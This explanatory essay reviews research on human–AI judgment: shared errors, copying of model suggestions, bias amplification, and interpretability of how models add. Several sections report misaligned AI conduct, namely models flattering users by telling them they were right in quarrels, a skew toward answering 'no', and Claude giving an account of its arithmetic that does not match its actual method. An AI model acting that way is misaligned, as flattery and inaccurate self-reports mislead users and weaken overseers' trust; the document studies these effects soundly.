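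When Sonnet and people disagreed about household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, Sonnet usually accepted the task and people refused it. This happened with 48 unsafe tasks and 15 safe ones. People accepted only two unsafe tasks and one safe task that Sonnet refused. In another dataset, a simulated trading agent received an insider tip and then reported to its manager. Sonnet wrongly labeled as deceptive 31 honest reports that people judged correctly, and people made the opposite mistake on two.

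When the people and the model disagree, the model is right 55% of the time, so a rule for choosing between their answers has to be right more often than that to do better than the model alone. The researchers tested rules based on how confident the people and the model were, using 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the best-scoring rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two judges.

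Some rules helped a little. When people worked unaided, one rule raised Sonnet's accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%, but always picking the right judge for each item would have raised it to 79.1%.

The rules failed mainly because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence can also be measured by how often the model repeats an answer, but on the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where people were right. A rule that favored consistent answers therefore selected Sonnet's wrong answer in those cases.

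The researchers also had a language model read each question and choose between people and an AI. Its instructions described where people had done better in an earlier study of other tasks. On average, its choices did no better than the AI alone, which suggests that knowing where people and models differ on one set of tasks may not help much on another.

These results apply to tasks that models still often get wrong. Shi and colleagues left out datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more, because combining judgments adds little when one judge is already almost perfect. The raters were not specialists, and experts might have corrected more errors or different ones.

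### How help from a model removes the difference

Giving people help from a model may be a simpler way to combine human and machine judgments. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three answers to each item, with a short reason for each. To discourage raters from simply accepting Sonnet's top answer, the researchers showed the suggestions in random order and hid its confidence.

People's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the items Sonnet got right it rose by 7.3 percentage points. These figures imply the following results for every 100 items:

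| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Only the people right | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Only the model right | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Both wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| Total right if someone always picks the right judge | 78.0 | 72.4 |

People's overall accuracy hardly fell, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors than before. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers and the model's would score 5.6 percentage points lower.

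One would expect this if people sometimes copied the model without being able to tell when it was wrong. Suppose a rater copies Sonnet's answer on 44% of items, chosen at random, and otherwise answers as she would have alone. Her accuracy falls from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet gets wrong, which matches what the researchers found, and rises from 76.3% to 86.7% on the items it gets right. The researchers found 83.6% on the items Sonnet got right, so its suggestions helped slightly less than random copying would have. One reason may be that Sonnet could search the web when it answered two of the datasets itself, but not when it made suggestions to raters.

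A person can correct a model only if she would have answered differently. When she copies the model's answer, her agreement looks like a second opinion but adds no evidence that the answer is right. The model's reasons do not help her much either if they are as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones.

In one item, a user asked an AI assistant which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The assistant chose an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters without help correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the correct answer with a reason for it, but also an argument that the assistant had told the truth. Two of the three raters who saw these suggestions answered that the assistant had told the truth.

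Another kind of help divided each task into smaller questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was supposed to answer the ones it was sure of and leave the rest to the rater. Raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on the items Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the questions about culture, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

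Shi and colleagues could not confirm that they had randomly assigned raters to the different kinds of help, so differences between the groups may explain part of these results. Trials in medicine had similar results, though. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in how to use AI. In another trial, the model copied from clinicians. Among 58 sampled cases, its answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, but 3% of the time when it answered first.

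These results seem to conflict with Berger and colleagues' finding that people ignore too much good advice. Timing may explain the difference. People who have already formed a view tend to keep it, but Shi and colleagues' raters saw the model's suggestions before they answered. Asking people to answer first may therefore preserve their corrections but also lead them to ignore some good advice.

Another option is to show people the model's evidence without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work in which raters relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. People can then reason from the evidence and still reach a different answer from the model's.

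AI assistance does not always make people's errors more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that people who diagnosed cancer with AI assistance were more accurate and made more varied errors than people without it. Combining their votes also improved on their individual judgments by more than it did for the unassisted group. The AI may have corrected mistakes that many of them would have made, leaving mistakes that differed from person to person. But the study measured how often people shared errors with one another, so it doesn't show whether they still caught the AI's errors.

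### When people and models fail on the same items

People and models make different errors partly because they have different limits. Physicians make more mistakes when they are tired, while language models can invent facts or change their answer when the same information comes in a different order. But people and models can also make the same errors, because some cases are hard for anyone and language models learn from human writing, which contains human mistakes. Amoei and colleagues point to a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

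Human and machine forecasts can have similar errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22.

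Byun and Wilder show mathematically why this matters to someone who doesn't know how good the model is. She can be sure of improving her forecasts by using the model's only if

γ < δ × *v*

Here γ is the most that her errors and the model's might vary together, δ is the least that the model's forecasts might vary with the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error. The better she is at forecasting, the less shared error it takes to remove the guarantee. Suppose δ is 0.4. If half of the variation in her forecasts is error, she can tolerate shared error of up to 0.2. If only a tenth of it is error, the limit is 0.04.

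The researchers tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the models' instructions, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning. This made the correlation between human and model errors negative only in the social science experiments, where it fell to −0.34. Combining human and model forecasts there reduced the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

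This objection limits only what a person can be sure of gaining, and she may gain more. Byun and Wilder also prove that any new information in the model's forecasts will help her if she knows how accurate the model is and how its errors relate to hers. For the social science experiments, combining the forecasts reduced the error by about 3%, even with the ordinary instructions and positively correlated errors.

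The correlation of 0.96 may also be misleadingly high. The average squared error on ForecastBench was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model, whereas answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Forecasts that bad suggest something about the questions or the scoring affected both people and the model, so the correlation may be poor evidence of how similarly they reason.

A hospital that wants to rely on a clinician and a model making different errors would therefore need to measure how often both are wrong about its own patients. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example with 1,000 cases, in which the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71%. A hospital that assumed independence would see about twice as many shared errors as it expected, even though the clinician and the model were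 each right more than 90% of the time.

Such a check needs many cases because shared errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as expected by chance. They calculate that even a pair with fully independent errors would clearly pass this test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000 cases.

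### Errors that models share with one another

A developer could avoid paying human judges by having a second model check the first, but models seem to share more errors with each other than with people. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's results was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and the models. Choosing whichever judge was right on each test item would score 74.9% with the two models, but 78.1% to 79.1% with one model and people. Zöller and colleagues' results for diagnosis agree with this, as does the earlier finding that image classifiers' errors were more like one another's than like people's. The studies used different tasks and measures, so they can't show whether models are becoming more alike.

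A second model can still catch some errors, and it is cheaper and faster than a person. But a developer who chose it over human raters only because it was more accurate could be making a mistake. In Shi and colleagues' study, the human raters were slightly less accurate overall than Gemini, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

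## How a slightly biased system makes its users more biased

People who see a model's suggestion before they answer often copy its mistakes. Working with a model can also change how they judge later cases, even before they see its answers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that followed a small bias, or systematic error, as it passed from people to a neural network and then to other people. The network's bias was about five times as large as that of the people it learned from, an increase researchers call bias amplification. The people who then worked with the network picked up much of its bias.

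### Sad and happy faces

Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of one person's sad and happy expressions, so the researchers knew the right answer. Every set had a mirror set that was exactly as happy as the first was sad, so half of all the sets were sad. The participants showed a slight bias, answering "more sad" 53% of the time. That rate was 57% in the first block of trials and then fell to 52%.

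The researchers trained a convolutional network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as more sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it got 96% of the new sets right, so its design did not cause the bias towards "more sad".

A new group of 50 people first judged 150 sets on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They started with a small bias, which they lost with practice. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs. More importantly, the first answers they gave, before seeing the network's answer for that set, also became biased. The share that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, a much larger bias than the one they had started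 with when working alone.

### The same chain without a network

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people would amplify the bias as the network had, by replacing the network with another 50 people. These people saw 100 sets with the first group's answers, then judged ten new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the first group. Another 50 people then worked with the second group's answers and did not become more biased. Ten sets per person is a short test, and the network had learned from many more examples, but the difference between people and the network remained when both had identical training data.

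The network might have had more influence because its answers were more biased or because people trusted a computer more than a stranger. Two more groups of 50 therefore worked with a partner that the researchers had mislabelled:

| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI system's | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
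| The network's | A person's | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People's | An AI system's | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People's | A person's | 51.5% on average, with no clear trend | 11% |

Both explanations were partly right. People switched about two to three times as often when they thought the answers came from an AI system, regardless of the actual source. They also learned more bias from the network's answers than from people's, because the network's answers were more biased.

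It can be reasonable to learn from a system that seems better at the task, but this network was hardly better. It was right on 66% of the sets, compared with 63% for the people whose answers it had learned from.

### Why a small bias grows

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. They tested this by training it on four kinds of labels. In this table, bias means the share of "more sad" labels or answers above 50%:

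| Labels used in training | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| People's answers | 63% | 3% | 15% |
| Random, but with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3% | 50% |

The last row is the easiest to explain. When the labels are random, nothing about the faces helps to predict them, and every set has a 53% chance of the label "more sad". A network that gave that answer 53% of the time, at random, would match the labels in

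0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.502

or about 50% of cases. A network that always answered "more sad" would match them in 53%. Training rewards the network for matching the labels, so it learns to give that answer every time. A lead of 53 to 47 becomes 100 to 0.

In general, a classifier that gets as many labels right as possible answers "more sad" whenever

P("more sad" | faces) > ½

and it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.53 or 0.99. People's answers depended partly on the faces, so the network exaggerated their bias less than it did with random labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 sets are of three kinds:

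| Kind of set | Number of sets | People who answer "more sad" | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly happy | 35 | 30% | More happy |
| Borderline | 30 | 60% | More sad |
| Clearly sad | 35 | 70% | More sad |

People answer "more sad" 53% of the time overall, but the classifier gives that answer for 65 of the 100 sets. The real network was right on only 66% of the sets, so it can't have sorted them this neatly, but the same rule would also push its answers toward "more sad".

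The rule also explains why the bias did not grow when nearly all the labels were correct. Switching 3% of all the labels to "more sad" affects only about 6% of the happy sets, so a happy set is still far more likely to be labeled "more happy". The switched labels would not have changed a perfect classifier's answers. The real network kept the 3% bias, perhaps because it could not always classify borderline sets correctly, and a few extra "more sad" labels could change its answer on those sets.

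People's answers in this experiment leaned slightly in one direction, but they varied so much that most of the errors cancelled out. The network magnified this slight human bias by turning it into a fixed rule, which it applied more consistently than people did. In the terms that Hägele and colleagues used for language models, it converted variance into bias.

A developer could avoid some of this by having the network output a probability instead of its best guess. It would then output 53% for a set with random labels, and a user could see that this was barely better than a coin toss. But a system that has to choose one answer, as most classifiers do in practice, gets more labels right by always choosing the more likely one.

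### Biased, noisy and accurate advice

Consistency also makes a bias easier for people to learn. Glickman and Sharot tested this with a different task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of 100 dots moved from left to right. They wrote three simple programs to act as the AI system. One was always right, another overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and the third was too high or too low at random, with the same average size of error as the biased program.

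On each trial, participants gave their own estimate, decided how much weight to give the program's estimate, and only then saw it. They therefore could not copy the program's answer, so any change in their own estimates had to come from what they had learned on earlier trials.

After 30 trials with the biased program, participants' average overestimate had risen from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. The noisy program's errors were just as large on average, but it did not reliably bias participants. With the accurate program, the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up studies where people used one program for longer. Those who used the biased program ended up with a bias of about 5 points, and those who used the accurate one reduced their error by about 3.6 points.

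People therefore seem to learn whatever a system consistently shows them, so an accurate system can correct human biases and a biased one can create them. These changes were small compared with the program's own 25-point bias, but participants underestimated them, and people who do not notice that their judgment has shifted have no reason to correct it. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, though the measured effects were equally large.

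### Pictures of financial managers

The dot programs were artificial, so Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used system that makes pictures from written descriptions. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up about 44% of financial managers.

Participants looked at six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time. They then saw a series of the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task, choosing the White man 38.2% of the time. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no such increase.

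The participants knew that an AI system had made the pictures, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The researchers tested them straight afterwards, so they do not know how long the effect lasts. But people look at a picture for about 1.5 seconds while scrolling on a phone, so many probably get this kind of exposure without seeking it.

Part of the loop is still a prediction. In the face experiment, the chain ended with the people who worked with the network, and nobody trained a second network on their answers. If someone had, that network would probably have exaggerated their 61% further, by the same rule. Outside the laboratory, people also get feedback from other sources, and the participants in this experiment lost their initial bias when they practised alone.

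### Moral advice from language models

Language models learn from human writing and then from human judgments of their answers, so they could pick up human biases at either stage. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) first compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic moral dilemmas. People tend to think that causing harm by acting is worse than allowing the same harm by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people did.

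Some of the models' biases had no human counterpart. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose to help others about half the time, whether helping meant changing something or leaving things as they were. The four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, also chose to help about half the time when it required a change, but they did so 99.25% of the time when it required none, such as staying in a job that benefits many people.

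The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Someone whose roommate needs help during an important call could ask whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on the call. A model with this bias may answer "no" to both. Rewording questions this way changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A user would not expect this from a human adviser and would have to ask the question both ways to discover it.

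Cheung and colleagues found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from the online forum Reddit. They also compared models with and without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. In the face experiment, by contrast, the network took its bias directly from the data. Training on human preferences might similarly exaggerate a slight preference among raters by rewarding whichever answer most of them like, but the comparison does not show that this happened.

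Results like these depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Cheung and colleagues' main findings held across several sets of dilemmas. The bias towards "no" is itself an example of sensitivity to how a question is asked.

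Not all models prefer inaction, either. In an experiment reported in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o advised pulling it 41.5% of the time and advised against it 30.7% of the time. The reasoning model o1-mini advised pulling it 99.2% of the time. Whichever answer is right, a model that gives nearly everyone the same advice on a question that divides people could make their opinions more uniform.

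### Whether to remove human biases from models

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that developers would not make their models neutral by removing every human bias. They accept that developers should reduce social stereotypes, but their argument is about cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from formal standards of reasoning.

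One argument is that these biases are often useful. For example, most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. This preference is a logical mistake, but a physician may have chosen the more hopeful wording because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, and a patient who responds to the wording is using that information.

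Dentella and colleagues also argue that correcting a bias requires deciding what the right answer is. Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction would keep going straight. Without that bias, the car would still need a rule for whom to hit, and people disagree about the rule, so the car still wouldn't be neutral. They worry that users would nevertheless assume a "debiased" model is impartial and trust it too much.

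Dentella and colleagues' argument works best where there is no agreed right answer. The face experiment had a right answer. Exactly half the sets were sad, so a network that classified 65% of them as sad was wrong. They also apply the argument to the bias towards "no", where it is less convincing. If a model advises someone not to leave a call and also not to stay on it, she cannot follow both pieces of advice, and that is a problem whichever theory of ethics is correct.

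### Social biases that direct questions miss

A developer who wants to remove a stereotype from a model first has to find it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reviews evidence that models' social biases often don't show up when the models are asked about them directly. In one study, models described African Americans positively when asked. But they were more likely to give a speaker a lower-status job, convict him of a crime or sentence him to death when the same content was written in African American English instead of standard American English.

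The reviewers blame part of this on training that teaches models to give acceptable answers. That training reduces the visible bias in the answers but seems to leave the underlying associations in place. A user who tests a model by asking its opinion of a group could therefore be badly wrong about how it will treat members of that group.

These biases can also reach users. The review describes a hiring experiment in which people who worked with a moderately biased system favoured whichever racial group it favoured, to almost the same degree. People resisted only when the system's bias was extreme. In this respect, a moderate bias may do more harm than an extreme one, because people don't resist it.

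Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that biases compound as one generation of models influences the text and feedback used to train the next. Some of the studies they cite found stronger biases in newer models, but the increase could have other causes, such as the models' size, and the studies do not show that it came through users. Dentella and colleagues, by contrast, cite work in which newer models had fewer cognitive biases. Both claims can be true, since a model could improve at logic puzzles while its stereotypes got worse.

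The reviewers recommend a public register of each model's biases, including tests that do not mention the group in question. They also suggest a rule, like the one for refrigerators' energy use, that would prohibit new models from being more biased than the current standard allows. The rule would not require developers to eliminate bias, which the reviewers consider unrealistic.

### Advice that takes the user's side

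Unlike the biases described so far, which push every user in the same direction, flattery strengthens whatever each user already believes. A model's tendency to agree with its users or praise them is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the 11 models it tested approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The figure in the version later published in *Science* is 49%, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026).

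One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of the chosen posts, the forum had voted that the writer was at fault. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. Reddit votes are an imperfect moral standard, and Cheng and colleagues note that the votes probably reflect American norms.

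The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. Those who read the flattering reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about 1.5 points lower. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were in the same direction but smaller, at about one point for being in the right and half a point for willingness to make amends.

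Both experiments compared flattering replies with replies that did not flatter, so they can't show how much flattery changed people's minds compared with getting no advice. They also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Still, one short conversation made a measurable difference to how people saw a real quarrel of their own, possibly because the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

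A model that sides with whoever is asking could tell both people in a quarrel that they are right. Each would become more certain, although an average over all users would show no bias towards either side. A friend might also take the user's side, but most people have several friends, and some of them will disagree.

The participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again. Developers train models partly on users' approval, so this human bias toward agreement could make later models more flattering and can lead them to agree with nearly everyone.

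### Beliefs that grow in long conversations

A chatbot's replies depend on everything the user has written so far in the conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this can create a feedback loop within a single long conversation. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. For example, suppose a user says she suspects her colleagues are against her, and the chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. She takes this as outside confirmation and writes with more conviction, and the chatbot then bases its next reply on what she wrote.

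In 300 simulated conversations of this kind, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee whose team had not invited her to lunch, and another played the chatbot. A third copy rated how paranoid each message was on a scale from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the user predicted more paranoid replies from the chatbot, with a coefficient of 0.450, and more paranoid replies predicted more paranoid next messages from the user, with a coefficient of 0.374.

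These figures show that the user and the chatbot influence each other, but they alone don't show that paranoia keeps growing. If the figures are in rating points, one extra point of paranoia in the user's message adds 0.45 points to the chatbot's reply, which adds about 0.17 points (0.45 × 0.374) to the user's next message. Paranoia would keep growing only if enough of it also persisted from message to message.

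The simulation is also weak evidence about people, because no people took part. The researchers told the model playing the user how paranoid to be, and told the chatbot how to respond, from encouraging the suspicion to asking questions about it. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call much of their proposal speculative. Two of them have seen similar patterns in their own psychiatric patients, but such cases can't show whether the chatbot caused the illness or the patient was already becoming ill when they turned to it.

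Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week trial of 981 people in which those who chose to spend more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But loneliness may have been the reason they used it so much. Dohnány and colleagues think people who are isolated or prone to delusions face the greatest risk because they have fewer chances to check a belief with someone else.

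### When models influence one another

A loop can also form among models alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose songs to download. Each copy of a language model was given the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, but not others, the copies could see how many recommendations each song already had.

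When the copies could see the counts, songs that happened to get an early lead pulled further ahead. The researchers measured how far each song's share of the recommendations, *p*, moved from its share *q* when the copies judged independently:

*D* = sum over all songs of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

When the songs appeared in random order with their counts, *D* was on average about nine times as large for the 13 models as it had been for people. The difference in the shift may be smaller than that, because *D* grows faster than the shift. If two songs would each get half of the recommendations independently, a split of 60 to 40 gives a *D* of 0.020 and a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.193. The second *D* is nearly ten times as large, though the shift from an even split is only three times as large.

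The comparison with people is also rough, because people could listen to the songs and the models only read the lyrics. But the models were less likely than people to return to the songs they would have preferred independently. Models trained to reason were less affected than the others, and when the songs appeared in order of popularity, GPT-5 followed the crowd about as much as people had.

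## How a language model adds two numbers, and whether its concepts can be read

The song experiment measured models by counting their recommendations. Interpretability research instead tries to work out what a model represents and computes from its internal numbers. Addition is a good test because people can say exactly how they do it on paper. They add the last digits, carry a one if the total is ten or more, and move on to the next digits. Researchers have traced how two neural networks add and found that neither uses this carrying step.

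### Adding on a clock

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. This is modular addition, in which one adds the numbers, divides by the size of the clock and keeps the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this on a clock of 113 numbers.

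The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others, so it had only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right, which meant it had found a general method.

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too big. The network turns each number into an angle. Suppose the clock has *p* numbers, evenly spaced around a circle. The number *a* then sits at the angle *wa*, where

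*w* = 2π*k* / *p*

and *k* is a whole number. If *k* is 1, counting from 0 to *p* goes around the circle once, and if *k* is 2, it goes around twice. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which give the point's horizontal and vertical position.

To add *b*, the network rotates the point for *a* by the angle for *b*, using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

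sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It never has to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the point back to where it started. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine peaks at 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. On a clock with a prime number of positions, such as 113, this happens only when *c* is the correct remainder.

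On a clock of 7, for example, 5 + 4 should give 2. With *k* = 1, the point for 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas give

(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

(−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for 2. These are the scores for each possible answer, using one, two or three turns around the circle:

| Possible answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
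|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With *k* = 1 alone, on a clock of 113, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so even a slight inaccuracy could produce a wrong answer. Adding several waves solves this, because they all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The trained network used five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

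Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five waves from its scores sharply increased its error. Keeping only those five waves reduced the error by 70%, so the rest of the scores had been making the network slightly less accurate.

Once the researchers knew the wave method, they could see that it had been forming since about the 1,400th pass, thousands of passes before the network improved on new sums. Tests alone would have shown a long period without progress and then a sudden jump. But the researchers had to study the finished network to learn which waves to look for, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

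The network adds in a strange way, but it uses waves of a kind mathematicians have understood for centuries. Multiplication on a clock at first seemed harder to explain, because researchers who analysed networks trained on it found a mixture of all the possible waves and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the analysis, which had put the numbers in the wrong order.

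On a clock of 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, counting from the power of 0. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their places in this list, 2 and 3, and look up the number in place 5, which is also 5. This matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers in this kind of order, a few clear waves appeared again. The network had turned multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does.

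A representation may therefore look unreadable only because researchers are using the wrong mathematics. But learning to read one network's representations doesn't guarantee that researchers can read another's. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned different methods for the same addition task.

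### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A network that only adds on a clock is far simpler than a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that it splits the work of adding 36 and 59 between two parallel paths.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to look up the last digit of the answer, 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The lookup resembles human arithmetic, since people also memorise sums of single digits, but the model uses the rough estimate instead of carrying the 1.

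This is hard to see in the model directly, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method in detail. The substitute has 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any moment. Many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. To find out what the addition features respond to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

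They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer, and dropped the weak connections, leaving a diagram of the main steps. The substitute does not copy the model perfectly, so the diagram is only a hypothesis about the model. To test it, the researchers suppress or replace features inside the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

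The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a citation to the journal *Polymer*, because the model was working out the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected, which is good evidence that the model handles the last digit separately.

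### The explanation Claude gives

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in this exchange and found the same two paths.

The researchers suggest that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating the many human explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments to its connections made its answers more accurate. Training did not require the explanation to match the method, so the false account is not evidence that Claude was trying to deceive anyone.

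A user can follow the steps in Claude's explanation to confirm that the answer is 95, but the explanation doesn't show how Claude works or where it might fail. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make that mistake with 52 + 41, where there is nothing to carry. If Claude's rough path put the second total near 99, though, Claude might answer 103, which ends in 3 like the correct answer, 93. Lindsey and colleagues do not report such an error, but the two paths would allow it, and Claude's explanation would give a user no reason to expect it.

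Anyone can check the answer to a sum. But if a bank asked a model why it had recommended refusing a loan, the model might give a fluent explanation that left out the real reason, and the bank would have no simple way to tell. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is different, because the model can use that text to reach the answer.

Some of Claude's other methods look more familiar. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. But Claude also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside these two steps.

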